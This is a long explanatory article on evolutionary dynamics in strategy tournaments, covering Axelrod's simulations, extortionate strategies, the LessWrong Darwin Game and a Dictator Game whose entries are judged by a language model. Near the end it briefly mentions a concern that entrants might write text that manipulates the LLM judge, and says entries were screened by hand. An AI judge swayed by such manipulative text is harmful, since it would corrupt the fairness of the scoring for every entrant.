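At the Nash equilibrium, everyone invests 18.75 and earns 106.25. If one player invests 25 instead, that player's payoff falls to 105.77, but the others' payoffs fall further, to 104.33, so the player is safer despite earning less. The best investment for survival is 25, which guarantees a player at least the average score of the others whatever they do.

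Investments under selection pressure were close to 25. Groups with random replacement made larger and more erratic investments, so selection pressure raised average payoffs.

### Rare newcomers and alpha-Rank

Players may occasionally switch to a random strategy, which biologists call mutation. If mutations are rare enough, each new strategy either takes over or dies out before the next mutation. Fudenberg and Imhof (2006) proved in *Imitation Processes with Small Mutations* that the population then spends almost all its time with everybody using the same strategy. The chance of moving from everybody using strategy i to everybody using strategy j is the chance that a j player appears times the chance that j then takes over. These moves form a Markov chain, a process in which the next state depends only on the current one, and the chain determines the fraction of time the population spends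 on each strategy.

With constant payoffs and equal mutation rates, the fraction of time the population uses strategy i is proportional to exp(β(N − 1)u_i). This is the logit formula with β multiplied by N − 1. With two strategies, N = 24 and βd = 0.1, where d is their payoff difference, the population uses the better strategy 90.9% of the time. A single mutant with the better strategy still fails to take over about 90% of the time, compared with 99% for a mutant with the worse one.

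Population size can change the winner. In one of Fudenberg and Imhof's examples, each of three strategies is the best reply to itself, and they earn 1, 2.5 and 4 respectively when everyone uses them. With 10 players, the population spends 71.6% of the time on the strategy that earns 1. With 50, it spends 91.8% of the time on the one that earns 4. Mutation rates can also change the winner. If users of the strategy that earns 2.5 switch by mistake a hundred times less often than the others, a population of 10 spends 86.7% of its time on that strategy, up from 6.1%.

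*α-Rank* (Omidshafiei, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2019) uses such a chain to rank AI programs. The method starts from a table of match results, calculates the takeover probability for each pair of programs, and ranks the programs by the fraction of time the population spends on each. The paper applies it to versions of the Go program AlphaGo, to poker and to simulated football, among others. Three strategies that beat each other in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors, each get one third of the time.

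When alpha-Rank models a single population, it compares the two players' scores in their match against each other, so it ignores how a strategy does against itself. In the Hawk-Dove game with V = 2 and C = 4, a Hawk earns 2 more than the Dove it meets, so alpha-Rank places Hawk far above Dove. Yet the stable mixture is half Hawks and half Doves, and in a population of only Hawks, each earns −1.

The ranking can also depend on β. *Extrapolating Weak Selection in Evolutionary Games* shows that with rare mutations and pairwise copying, the order of the strategies changes for some payoff tables as selection becomes stronger.

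*Stochastic Evolutionary Dynamics of Trust Games with Asymmetric Parameters* (2020) treats mutation as rare below a rate of 1/(N ln N), which is about 1.3% for 24 players and 0.2% for 100. Above that rate, several strategies are often present at once, so the organiser has to simulate the mixed population.

### When luck earns a bonus

Scores are often noisy, because matches contain random moves or a player happens to meet easy opponents. Suppose a strategy's players have normally distributed scores with mean u and variance s², and each player's weight grows by exp(β × that player's own score). If many players use the strategy, its total weight grows by the average of these factors:

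exp(βu + β²s²/2)

A steady payoff of u + βs²/2 would give the same factor, so noise adds βs²/2 to the strategy's effective payoff. This happens because the exponential curve bends upwards, so lucky players gain more weight than unlucky ones lose. The table compares a noisy strategy, with an average score of 3.0 and s = 1, to a steady one that always scores 3.2.

| How scores become weights | Noisy, mean 3.0 | Steady, 3.2 |
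|---|---|---|
| Exponential (β = 1), each player's own score | 33.1 | 24.5 |
| Exponential (β = 1), strategy's average score | 20.1 | 24.5 |
| Squared, each player's own score | 10.0 | 10.24 |
| Proportional (C = 0), each player's own score | 3.0 | 3.2 |

When softmax weights each player by their own score, the worse strategy takes over for any β above 0.4, because the exponential gives extra weight to a strategy with variable scores. Averaging the scores within each strategy before applying the exponential removes this advantage, and the steady strategy wins.

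Pairwise copying gives no such bonus. Noise makes learners misjudge who is better more often, but it is as likely to favor one player as the other, so the better strategy keeps an edge. Traulsen and colleagues suggested that random payoffs might act like a change in β. The effect can be large. Even if learners always copy the higher score, the steady player beats the noisy one in only 57.9% of comparisons. A single steady newcomer then takes over a large population of noisy players about 27% of the time, instead of always.

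Noise that affects all of a strategy's players at once can also hurt the strategy, because proportional reweighting favours steady payoffs over uneven ones with the same total, as in the earlier example with two specialists and a generalist. *Evolutionary game with stochastic payoffs in a finite island model* (2023) reports a similar effect in a finite population divided into groups, where a strategy is generally more likely to take over when its payoffs vary less.

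### Are the survivors the most skilled?

In *When More Selection is Worse*, Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017) asked whether the companies that survive longest are the most capable. They simulated 50 firms, where each firm's performance is its skill, either 0 or 1, plus a random amount of luck. Each period, the 10% with the lowest performance leave, and new firms replace them, half of them skilled.

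If luck changes every period, the share of skilled firms keeps rising. If each firm keeps its initial luck forever, the skilled share still rises when luck is normally distributed. When fixed luck comes from a long-tailed distribution, in which extreme values are much more common, the skilled share rises at first but then falls back to almost 50%.

This happens because the performance needed to survive keeps rising. The table shows what proportion of the firms above a given threshold are skilled when half of all firms are skilled. The long-tailed distribution is the Cauchy, which Denrell and colleagues used.

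| Performance above | Normal luck | Long-tailed luck |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.9% | 66.7% |
| 3 | 94.4% | 59.0% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 52.6% |

When luck is long-tailed, a firm that performs above 10 must have been extremely lucky, and one point of skill hardly affects its chance of performing that well. In this case, firms that have survived for 20 periods are more likely to be skilled than those that have survived for 100.

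Denrell and colleagues also review studies in which selection removes capable firms because their performance varies more. Firms that learn and adjust can do better in the long run, but their worst periods are worse, so a rule that removes the lowest performers may eliminate them before they benefit from learning. Exponential weighting of individual scores instead favors variable performance.

Luck can persist when a tournament plays every match once and reuses the scores in every round. Suppose one strategy is truly better by 0.1 points, and the measured gap has a standard error of 0.1. The worse strategy then has a 16% chance of looking better, and if it does, exponential reweighting makes it take over, and more rounds don't correct the error. If the organiser replays the matches each round and averages scores within each strategy, the chance that the worse strategy is ahead after ten rounds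 is 0.08%.

### Rounding, mutation and matches

Suppose an organiser applies exponential reweighting to 24 players and rounds each strategy to the nearest whole player. With βd = 0.1, a single player with the better strategy becomes 1.10 players after one round, which rounds back to 1. The better strategy never grows if it starts with six players or fewer. If it starts with seven, it grows to 17 and stops, because the next step would take it only to 17.49. The two strategies then appear to coexist, but the worse one survives only because of the rounding.

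Rounding to the nearest player also keeps a single player with a worse strategy in the tournament, as long as βd is above about −0.71. Rounding down would remove that player as soon as the strategy's expected number of players fell below one. The organiser can avoid both problems by storing exact shares and rounding only to set up matches.

Drawing players at random in proportion to each strategy's share is unbiased, but it can eliminate small strategies. A strategy with 5% of the population has a 29% chance of getting none of 24 players, while one with 25% has a 0.1% chance. With 200 players, the 5% strategy almost always gets at least one.

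Mutation can bring a lost strategy back. If each of 24 players has a 1% chance per round of switching to a strategy picked at random from a list of five, a missing strategy returns about once every 21 rounds. With βd = 0.1 under pairwise copying, it needs about ten returns on average to take over, or roughly 200 rounds.

Playing more matches reduces the luck in each score, but only if the organiser averages the results. Averaging ten matches cuts the variance bonus to a tenth, so in the example above the steady strategy wins even when individual scores count. Adding the ten scores instead multiplies both the bonus and the payoff gap by ten, so the noisy strategy still wins.

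A few matches may be enough to compare strategies, but judging by a single move can change the result. Glynatsi, McAvoy and Hilbe (2024), in *Evolution of reciprocity with limited payoff memory*, simulated 100 players who copied each other in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. When cooperating gave the other player ten times what the cooperator gave up, players cooperated 98% of the time if they compared average payoffs, but only 51% if they compared payoffs from a single move.

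Suppose a cooperator gives up 1 point to give the opponent 10, and cooperators forgive a defection 60% of the time. Among them, a defector averages about 6 points per move and a cooperator 9, so cooperation does better on average. But the defector earns 10 on 60% of moves, so a comparison based on a single move often favours defection. Comparing results over two or three moves instead brought cooperation close to the level reached with full averages.

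In *Random matching in adaptive dynamics*, Ellison, Fudenberg and Imhof (2009) proved that the effect of noise from random matching fades as matches increase if small changes in payoffs cause only small changes in behaviour, as under pairwise copying. The noise can matter even with many matches when everyone switches at once to the strategy with the highest average payoff and mutations are very rare.

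In the earlier stag hunt, hunting hare always earns 3 and two stag hunters earn 4 each. If 24 players all play each other, it takes 19 stag hunters to convert a population of hare hunters, but only 6 hare hunters to convert a population of stag hunters. The population therefore spends most of its time hunting hare.

If players instead meet in random pairs, two stag hunters can convert the whole population when they happen to meet, because they earn 4 and everyone copies them. Switching the population back to hare takes at least five hare hunters. The population now spends most of its time hunting stag, for any finite number of random pairings per round.

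## Did the winner take over in tournaments of programmed strategies?

Axelrod used the scores from his second round-robin tournament to simulate 1,000 further generations in which successful programs became more common. Tit for tat won the round robin and had the largest share at the end of the simulation, but it didn't take over.

### Axelrod's thousand generations

The tournament had 62 entries plus a program that moved at random. Each pair played five matches, which lasted 151 moves on average, and Axelrod recorded the scores in a table. In the simulation, every program began with 1/63 of the population. Axelrod applied proportional reweighting in each generation, with no background fitness.

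The eleven lowest-ranked programs lost half of their starting share by the fifth generation, and the bottom third of the field had almost vanished by the fiftieth. Tit for tat began with 434.7 points per match, just ahead of the runner-up, a program by Danny Champion, which had 433.9. It never lost that lead, and after 1,000 generations it was still growing faster than any other program.

The winner made up only a little more than one sixth of the population, according to the game theorist Ken Binmore's review of Axelrod's later book *The Complexity of Cooperation*. *Twenty Years on* (Hoffmann, 2000) puts the combined share of all the programs that reciprocated cooperation at about 75%.

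Several programs survived because they earned the same from one another. Axelrod called 39 of the 62 entries "nice", meaning they were never the first to defect. Two nice programs cooperate with each other on every move and earn 3 × 151 = 453 points each, so they differ only in how they handle programs that defect first. As those programs die out, the nice ones all approach 453 points and their shares stop changing. Always Cooperate survived alongside tit for tat for the same reason in the earlier ten-move example.

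The only program in the top fifteen that was not nice was Paul Harrington's, which came eighth. It was a version of tit for tat that looked for opponents it could exploit. It defected on move 37 and then with increasing probability, but it stopped these random defections if the opponent retaliated immediately. Its share grew for about 200 generations, while there were plenty of programs to exploit. Once these became scarce, it depended on its scores against stronger programs. It earned less than 453 against eight of the top ten (including itself) and was extinct by generation 1,000.

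Knight and colleagues reran the round robin 25,000 times, and Harrington's program won 2.3% of the reruns. A program that reweighting would probably eliminate can therefore win a round robin by luck.

### Other starting shares and other entries

Binmore reports that Linster repeated the simulation from many other starting shares. Tit for tat ended with the largest share only about a quarter of the time. Linster also replaced the entries with all 26 programs that have at most two internal states. From a wide variety of starting shares, more than half of the final population used Grim. Like tit for tat, Grim never defects first, but once its opponent defects, it defects forever.

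Axelrod had also checked how much the mix of opponents mattered, by recalculating the round robin as if one kind of opponent counted five times as much. Tit for tat won five of the six versions. In the sixth, it lost to a program by Robert Leyland that had come 49th in the real tournament. Leyland's program cooperated at first and then tested how much it could get away with, which worked very well against the kind of opponent given extra weight in that version.

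Knight and colleagues added strategies from a library of 209 to the original field and calculated the round-robin winner for nearly 79 million combinations of up to four newcomers. Tit for tat won 85% of the tournaments with one newcomer, 72% with two, 61% with three and 75% with four. With all 209 added, the best original entry was Otto Borufsen's, in 16th place, and most of the strategies above it had been trained by computer search. Borufsen's program also finished above tit for tat when each move in the original tournament had a 1% chance of being flipped. These were round robins without reweighting, so they don't show which program would have taken over.

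The rerun also moved Champion's program from second place to twelfth. Knight and colleagues found an error in its surviving code that could carry a count of the opponent's cooperation from one match to the next, so they used a corrected version. It is not known whether the error affected the original result.

The code for Axelrod's first tournament is lost. The blog *Un peu de math* tried to recreate the tournament, and tit for tat came eighth, although the top eight had very similar scores. The original score table survives, and Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015) used it in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* to test a different format. They split the 15 programs into three groups of five, and the group winners met in a final. Across all 756,756 possible groupings, tit for tat reached the final more often than any other program but won only 11% of the tournaments. A program by Tideman and Chieruzzi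 won 30%.

Matches in the first tournament lasted exactly 200 moves, and two programs, one by Tideman and Chieruzzi and one by Stein and Rapoport, defected on the last two. Against tit for tat, each earned 198 × 3 + 5 + 1 = 600 points, and tit for tat earned 198 × 3 + 0 + 1 = 595. Against each other they earn 596 each, one point more than tit for tat earns against them, and against nice programs they score at least as well as tit for tat does. They therefore weakly dominate tit for tat. If only these two and the six other top programs remained, proportional reweighting would raise the pair's combined share from 25% to about 44% in 1,000 generations.

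In *Evolution in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma* (1992), Nachbar argues that cooperation did well in Axelrod's simulation because the set of strategies was limited. If every strategy for a match of known length were present, some would defect on the last move, others on the move before that, and so on until cooperation disappeared. Nachbar also found in simulations that partial cooperation can flourish for a long time before disappearing, so a population may seem to have settled when it hasn't. Binmore accepts the criticism but notes that none of the 63 programs was written to exploit the end of a match, and that Linster got similar results with matches that never end.

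### Extortionate strategies

Winning individual matches had little to do with success in these tournaments. Rapoport and colleagues count twelve match wins in the first tournament for a program by Scott Feld, more than for any other program, yet it came eleventh. Tit for tat won no matches, because it can never outscore its opponent.

In 2012, Press and Dyson described zero-determinant strategies. Some of these, called extortionate, can guarantee themselves a larger share of the gains from cooperation than their opponent gets. Like tit for tat, zero-determinant strategies respond only to the last move, but they choose their next move at random with fixed probabilities. The table gives one example for Axelrod's payoffs.

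| Last move, own and opponent's | Chance of cooperating next | Change in own cooperation | (own points − 1) − 3 × (opponent's points − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| both cooperated | 22/26 | −4/26 | −4 |
| cooperated, opponent defected | 13/26 | −13/26 | −13 |
| defected, opponent cooperated | 7/26 | +7/26 | 7 |
| both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The third column is the chance of cooperating next, minus one if the strategy has just cooperated. Over a long match these changes must average zero, because the strategy stops cooperating about as often as it starts. The last column is always 26 times the third, so it must average zero too. Whatever the opponent does, then:

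own average − 1 = 3 × (opponent's average − 1)

Mutual defection earns each player 1 point per move, and the extortionate strategy gains three times as much above that level as its opponent does. Against Always Cooperate, it earns 3.73 points per move and the cooperator earns 1.91.

Press and Dyson's title says that such strategies "dominate any evolutionary opponent", meaning any opponent that changes its play to raise its own score. Such an opponent earns more by cooperating more, and whenever its score rises, the extortionate player's score rises three times as much.

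In a population, the same equation puts extortionate players at a disadvantage. When two of them meet, they earn equal averages, which the equation allows only if both average 1. An extortionate player also averages 1 against tit for tat, which earns the same as its opponent in a long match. A few extortionate players in a population of tit for tat would therefore earn 1 per move while everyone else earned nearly 3, and the extortionate players would die out.

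Extortion does better among players who always cooperate. It earns 0.73 more than they do when it is rare and 0.91 less when it is common, which gives a stable mixture where everyone earns 2.52. Extortionate players make up 44.4% of that mixture, a skilled minority of the kind described earlier. But Always Defect would earn 3.22 in that population and would invade it.

Adami, Schossau and Hintze (2016) argue in *Evolutionary game theory using agent-based methods* that a strategy's success should be judged against the strategies it actually meets, which change over time. A new strategy can cause a once-dominant one to die out. Reweighting a fixed list leaves this out, so they favour simulations in which mutation keeps producing new strategies.

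Binmore cites long simulations by Probst in which tit for tat and similar strategies did well at first, but strategies that start by trying to exploit the opponent won in the end. The simplest of these, Tat for Tit, defects first and changes its move whenever the opponent defects. Two copies playing each other defect once and then cooperate for the rest of the match. Tat for Tit and tit for tat fall into a repeating three-move pattern in which each averages 2 points per move. Because each earns about 3 against its own kind, whichever of the two starts with more than half of the population takes over.

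One generous zero-determinant strategy falls short of 3 points per move by twice as much as its opponent does. It never outscores an opponent that earns less than 3, but two copies earn 3 each. When Knight and colleagues added a set of strategies from an earlier zero-determinant tournament to Axelrod's field, this generous strategy won the round robin with 2.834 points per move. The other zero-determinant strategies were scattered through the ranking.

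### The 2020 Darwin Game

In 2020, members of the online forum LessWrong entered programs in an evolutionary tournament, which its organiser, lsusr, described in *The Darwin Game*. In each match, two programs played 100 turns, each choosing a whole number from 0 to 5 on every turn. If the two numbers added up to 5 or less, each program earned its own number in points. Otherwise, neither earned anything. Two programs could cooperate by taking turns to play 3 while the other played 2, so each averaged 2.5 points per turn. A program's share of the population in the next round was proportional to the total points its copies had earned, which is again proportional reweighting with no background fitness.

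Several entrants agreed to submit programs that would recognise one another, cooperate until round 90, and then each run their own secret code. Against outsiders, these programs played so that an aggressive opponent earned less than it would have by cooperating.

MeasureBot led for the first 20 rounds. EarlyBirdMimicBot, written by Multicore, a member of the group, overtook it between rounds 21 and 40 and eventually took over. MeasureBot died out around round 436, and the last rival was gone by round 1,208. The other members' bots died out before round 90, so their secret code never ran.

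EarlyBirdMimicBot could simulate its opponents by running their code, but Multicore heavily restricted this in case the code was malicious. MeasureBot did contain a trap for programs that simulated it. EarlyBirdMimicBot ended up simulating only Multicore's own helper programs, the PasswordBots. These recognised a friendly opponent by its moves and then played 2, letting that opponent take 3 every turn.

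Early on, smarter programs gained points by exploiting some very simple ones. But a simple program by an entrant called Insub came second. It started with 2. If the two programs' last numbers added up to 5, it copied the opponent's last number, so the two took turns playing 2 and 3. Otherwise, it chose at random between the larger of the two numbers and 5 minus that number, until the sum was 5.

One entrant explained the takeover by a rule that gave copies of the same program 2.5 points per turn automatically when they met. Different programs usually wasted a few turns working out who should play 3 first. Suppose this costs them d points per turn on average. If two programs remain and one has share x, its lead is:

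d × (2x − 1)

This is the matching game from earlier, so the program with more than half of the population takes over, but slowly. If d is 0.025 and the shares are 60% and 40%, the ratio between them grows by only 0.2% per round.

EarlyBirdMimicBot might not have taken over if the tournament had restricted simulation less. Multicore said it would have won faster, but would also have cooperated perfectly with one or two other programs, which would then have survived forever. In the formula, d would be zero. If copies had needed to decide for themselves who goes first, d could even have been negative, because identical programs have more trouble taking opposite roles. Two different programs could then have settled at a stable mixture.

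The outcome may also have depended on details of this run. Two earlier runs had errors in the game engine, and the group of clones won one of them.

### Knock-out pairing

The Darwin Game rewarded programs for meeting their own copies. In a knock-out contest, such meetings make no difference, because whichever copy wins, the same strategy advances. Veller and Rajpaul (2012), in *Purely competitive evolutionary dynamics for games*, studied a population that pairs up at random each round. When two different types meet, the winner's type replaces the loser's. Type i beats type j with probability:

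w_ij = u_ij / (u_ij + u_ji)

Here u_ij is the payoff of type i against type j. Adding up all the ways in which a type can advance gives:

new x_i = x_i × (1 + Σ x_j (2w_ij − 1))

The number 2w_ij − 1 is the chance of winning minus the chance of losing. The formula is therefore proportional reweighting with a background fitness of 1 in a zero-sum game with that number as the payoff.

Veller and Rajpaul call a type dominant if it earns more than its opponent when matched with any other type. They proved that with three types, a dominant one takes over from any starting mixture that contains it. Their definition differs from dominance in game theory, and under the reweighting rules discussed earlier, a type that beats all others head to head can still die out.

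With knock-out pairing, the extortionate strategy would beat Always Cooperate in 66% of their matches. Starting from 1% of the population, it would pass half in round 16 and 99% in round 29, although it would then score only 1 point per move in all its matches. With proportional reweighting, its share would stop growing at 44.4%.

Tit for tat does even worse. In ten-move matches against Always Defect, it earns 0.9 per move and Always Defect earns 1.4, so Always Defect wins 61% of the time and takes over however rare it is at the start. Under proportional reweighting, Always Defect would die out if tit for tat had more than 5.9% of the population. Hoffmann reports that in simulations by Hirshleifer and Coll, removing the losers of each match also made it harder for cooperation to evolve.

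If each of the three types beats one of the others and loses to the third, as in rock-paper-scissors, no type takes over. Veller and Rajpaul showed that the population ends up swinging between states in which one type makes up nearly all of it. But in a finite population, chance would end the swings. Adami and colleagues used the Moran process to simulate 1,024 players of a rock-paper-scissors game, and the population ended up all Scissors. They note that a single strategy always survives in such a game, but which one is random.

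Even rare mutation can prevent these swings. Suppose each type beats its victim two times out of three, and after each round a small fraction m of players switch to one of the other two types at random. When the shares are nearly equal, reweighting multiplies their distance from one third by about 1.018 each round, and mutation then multiplies it by 1 − 1.5m. The population settles at one third each if m is above about 1.2%.

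## What did a softmax analysis of an open-strategy tournament find?

In the Open-Strategy Dictator Game, every strategy is a short document in ordinary English that all the other players can read, whereas the organiser of the Darwin Game limited how far programs could examine one another. Glass analysed a tournament of nine such documents with logit reweighting, the softmax rule that doesn't carry over past shares. Under strong selection no document took over, and from most starting mixtures three of them each ended with a third of the population.

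### The game

One player, the dictator, starts with 60 and either shares it equally with the recipient or takes all of it. The recipient has no move. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, judges each game by reading both players' documents and working out what the dictator's document requires against that recipient. This lets a strategy share only with recipients who would share in the dictator's place. Earlier tournaments had tried this with computer programs. Glass reports that in a 2013 contest where programs received each other's source code, the top three ignored the code and played randomly.

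A player who receives v gets ln(1 + v) points, so all 60 units are worth 4.11 points and half of them 3.43. Each pair of documents meets twice, once in each role, and each document also plays a copy of itself. The two matches together have four possible results for a player:

| Result | Points |
|---|---|
| takes from an opponent who shares | 7.54 |
| both share | 6.87 |
| both take | 4.11 |
| shares with an opponent who takes | 3.43 |

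The payoffs are in the same order as in the Prisoner's Dilemma. A dictator loses 0.68 points by sharing, and a recipient gains 3.43 points when a dictator shares, so receiving one share makes up for giving about five.

| Strategy | Rule | Shares with | Number that share with it | Score | Weakly dominated by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror | share if the recipient would share with it | 8 | 8 | 59.05 | none |
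| Cooperation coalition | take from selfish strategies and from those generous to selfish ones | 3 | 7 | 59.01 | none |
| Chivalry | treat the recipient as the recipient would treat someone who always shares | 5 | 7 | 57.65 | none |
| Conditional cooperator | share with strategies that reciprocate | 7 | 7 | 56.30 | Coalition |
| Anti-exploiter | share with strategies that seem cooperative or kind | 8 | 7 | 55.62 | Mirror, Chivalry |
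| Universalizability | share if copies of the recipient would share with each other | 8 | 7 | 55.62 | Mirror, Chivalry |
| Intelligence | share if the recipient's decisions depend on its opponent in a complex way | 7 | 6 | 52.86 | Coalition, Conditional cooperator |
| Generous | always share | 9 | 5 | 48.08 | Mirror, Chivalry, Anti-exploiter, Universalizability |
| Selfish | always take | 0 | 1 | 40.43 | Coalition |

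Selfish finishes last because only Generous shares with it. Mirror beats the coalition by 0.05 points. The coalition saves 0.68 points against each of five opponents that Mirror shares with, but it loses 3.43 points because one of the five, Chivalry, retaliates.

Six of the nine entries are weakly dominated by other entries, and none is strictly dominated. An all-Selfish population is also a Nash equilibrium, because no player can earn more than 4.11 against a Selfish opponent.

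### Three strengths of selection

Glass looked for rest points of logit reweighting at β = 1, 5 and 20. There are two stable rest points at β = 20. The table gives each strategy's share of the population, with the smaller shares calculated from the payoffs.

| Strategy | β = 1 | β = 5 | β = 20, from 79.6% of starts | β = 20, from 20.4% of starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror | 19.8% | 37.2% | 33.3% | 30.0% |
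| Cooperation coalition | 17.0% | 31.4% | 33.3% | 0.8% |
| Chivalry | 14.2% | 1.3% | under 0.01% | 18.8% |
| Conditional cooperator | 12.6% | 29.6% | 33.3% | under 0.01% |
| Anti-exploiter | 11.1% | 0.2% | under 0.01% | 16.8% |
| Universalizability | 11.1% | 0.2% | under 0.01% | 16.8% |
| Intelligence | 7.1% | 0.1% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| Generous | 5.6% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | 16.8% |
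| Selfish | 1.6% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |

With β = 1, the strategies' shares follow the order of the leaderboard, and every strategy remains in use. With β = 5, three strategies hold 98% of the population. With β = 20, there are two outcomes, which Glass calls enforcement and protection. In enforcement, strategies that take from Generous hold two thirds of the population, and Generous disappears. In protection, Chivalry punishes whoever takes from Generous, and Generous survives. The percentages of starts come from 2,000 randomly drawn starting mixtures, so their standard error is about 0.9 percentage points.

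The leaderboard predicts these results poorly. Chivalry, which came third, nearly disappears in the more common outcome even though no entry dominates it. Conditional cooperator came fourth, and the coalition weakly dominates it, yet it ends with a third of the population. It does worse than the coalition only against Chivalry, Anti-exploiter, Universalizability and Intelligence, which are all nearly absent by then. In the protection outcome, three weakly dominated strategies together make up half of the population.

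Mirror came first but does not take over at any β. Against a population made up entirely of Mirrors, Mirror and seven of the other eight strategies each earn 6.87, and only Selfish earns less. Logit reweighting with β = 20 would therefore cut Mirror from 100% to 12.5% in one round.

### Why the two punishing norms exclude each other

The coalition and Chivalry both share with cooperators and take from Selfish, but they treat Generous differently. The coalition takes from anyone who always shares, because its document classes such players as "overly generous" for helping selfish strategies. Under Chivalry's document, players should treat opponents "as they would treat an innocent".

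The judge's published transcripts show how this leads to mutual punishment. In *Round 32*, Chivalry is the dictator and the coalition the recipient. The judge first determines that the coalition would take from Generous, so it has Chivalry take from the coalition. In *Round 20*, the roles are reversed. Under the coalition's document, any strategy that won't share with the coalition is selfish, and Chivalry won't, so the coalition takes too. Each earns 4.11 from the pair of matches instead of the 6.87 it would get from mutual sharing.

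Each norm therefore loses 2.76 points whenever it meets the other, and the rarer of the two meets the other more often. An even start leaves the population to one side very quickly:

1. Against an even field, the coalition earns 6.556 per opponent and Chivalry 6.406. Seven strategies share with each of them, but the coalition shares with two fewer, which saves it 2 × 0.68 / 9 = 0.15 points.
2. With β = 20, logit reweighting makes the ratio of their shares exp(20 × 0.15), or about 20. The coalition jumps to 46.1% of the population and Chivalry falls to 2.3%.
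3. Chivalry now meets the coalition in 46% of its matches and earns 1.27 points less than Mirror. The coalition meets Chivalry in only 2.3% of its matches and earns 0.06 less than Mirror.
4. Another round of softmax turns a gap of 1.27 into odds of about 100 billion to one against Chivalry.

| Share after, β = 20 | Mirror | Coalition | Chivalry | Conditional cooperator | The other five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
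| the start | 11.1% | 11.1% | 11.1% | 11.1% | 55.6% |
| 1 round | 51.5% | 46.1% | 2.3% | 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 2 rounds | 66.8% | 19.2% | under 0.01% | 14.0% | under 0.01% |
| 3 rounds | 33.3% | 33.3% | under 0.01% | 33.3% | under 0.01% |

With β = 1, the same gap of 0.15 gives the coalition only 16% more players than Chivalry after the first round, and both survive.

Chivalry can win if it starts well ahead of the coalition. According to the boundary Glass fitted to the 2,000 starts, the population ends in the protection outcome when Chivalry's starting share exceeds about 10% plus 1.3 times the coalition's. If the coalition starts with 11%, Chivalry needs about 24%. This rule predicts the outcome for 91% of the starts.

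A large starting share of Conditional cooperators also helps Chivalry, although they die out if Chivalry wins. The reason is a judgement recorded in *Round 67*. The judge had Conditional cooperator share with Chivalry because it assumed that a conditional cooperator would share with Generous and concluded that Chivalry would therefore reciprocate. But when Conditional cooperator plays Generous, the judge has it take, so Chivalry takes from Conditional cooperator while it shares, and earns 7.54, its best possible result.

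### Where the equal thirds come from

Mirror, the coalition and Conditional cooperator all share with one another. Once they are the only strategies left, each earns exactly 6.87 whatever its share, and nothing in the payoffs favours a split into thirds. The thirds come from logit reweighting, which splits ties equally, whereas exponential reweighting keeps whatever ratios existed before the tie. Here are the two rules on the same payoff table, both from an even start:

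| Rule | Mirror | Coalition | Conditional cooperator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit, β = 5 | 37.2% | 31.4% | 29.6% |
| Exponential, β = 5 | 85.5% | 13.3% | 1.2% |
| Logit, β = 20 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Exponential, β = 20 | 79.5% | 20.4% | 0.04% |

The same three strategies earn the top payoff under both rules, but exponential reweighting leaves Mirror with most of the population. Conditional cooperator fell to 0.1% in the first round at β = 20 and couldn't recover once the payoffs were equal. Exponential reweighting is the better model for a tournament in which successful strategies spread by copying.

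In a related experiment in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) applied the replicator equation to eight programs that could read each other's code in a Prisoner's Dilemma. One of them, DupocBot, cooperates only if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. All 1,000 random starts led to full cooperation, and in 955 of them the survivors were a program that always cooperates, a version of tit for tat, and DupocBot. These three tie because they earn the same from one another, so their final shares depended on their starting shares. DupocBot's final share ranged from 15% to 100%. Logit reweighting with a high β would have a rest point where each has about a third.

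### Other payoffs, motives and judges

Glass varied the payoffs by fixing the value of taking everything at 1 and changing σ, the value of half the endowment. With an endowment of 60 units and logarithmic points, σ is 0.835. Glass kept the decisions the same and matched β to the β = 20 analysis.

When σ is below 0.5, two players who share earn less than two who take, and Selfish wins, with 91% of the population at σ = 0.05. It falls to 9% at σ = 0.51 and less than 0.1% at σ = 0.55. A player who values each extra unit less than the one before has a σ of at least 0.5, so Selfish wins only if players prefer gambles to sure amounts.

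The second threshold, 0.8, is where the protection outcome becomes stable under very strong selection. Suppose Mirror, Chivalry, Anti-exploiter, Universalizability and Generous have a fifth of the population each. Each earns 2σ per opponent, or 10σ against all five. A newcomer from the coalition would earn:

- 2σ against Mirror, by mutual sharing
- 1 against Chivalry, by mutual taking
- 1 + σ against each of the other three, by taking from players who share

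The total is 4 + 5σ, which is less than 10σ only if σ is above 0.8. In the simulations, the protection outcome appeared at σ = 0.82, and 48% of starts led to it by σ = 0.95.

But this threshold depends on the tournament including both Anti-exploiter and Universalizability, which behave identically. A newcomer from the coalition profits from both. If the tournament had included only one of them, the newcomer would earn 3 + 4σ against four opponents instead of 8σ, and the threshold would be 0.75. With logarithmic points, protection would then be possible for endowments above about 10, compared with 26 in the actual tournament.

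Glass also tested authors with different motives for choosing a strategy. Some care only about their own payoff, some about the total payoff of both players, and some about an equal mix of the two. When 40% of authors were selfish, 40% had mixed motives and 20% cared only about the total, the protection outcome disappeared and every starting point led to enforcement. If the rest are selfish, about 11% of authors caring about the total is enough to remove the protection outcome.

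The payoffs may explain this. When a few coalition players remain, a selfish author does better by fighting them with Chivalry (losing 2.76) than by being exploited (losing 3.43). Being exploited gives a better total payoff, because one-sided taking loses only 2.76 in total, while mutual taking loses 5.51. Authors who care about the total therefore move from Chivalry towards the strategies the coalition exploits, and the coalition grows.

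Two other language models judged the same 81 pairings. GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with the original decisions in 97.5% of cases and Claude Fable 5 in 96.3%. Every original decision matched the majority decision of the three judges. The judges disagreed on five pairings, each time about how to classify a conditional strategy.

The 20-to-1 odds after the first round depend entirely on two of the five disputed decisions, namely whether the coalition should take from Anti-exploiter and whether it should take from Universalizability. If it had shared with both, it would have shared with five strategies, as many as Chivalry did, and the 0.15 gap between the coalition and Chivalry would have been zero.

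Mirror's lead also depends on how the judge resolves a circular rule. When two Mirrors meet, each should share if the other would, so the document is consistent with either both sharing or both taking. The judge chose sharing. If it had chosen taking in that one match, Mirror would have scored 56.30 and tied with Conditional cooperator for third place.

When Glass announced the project in 2025, a reader objected that entrants might do best by writing text that manipulates the judge. The organiser's answer was to review entries by hand and reject clear attempts.

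### Shares as beliefs

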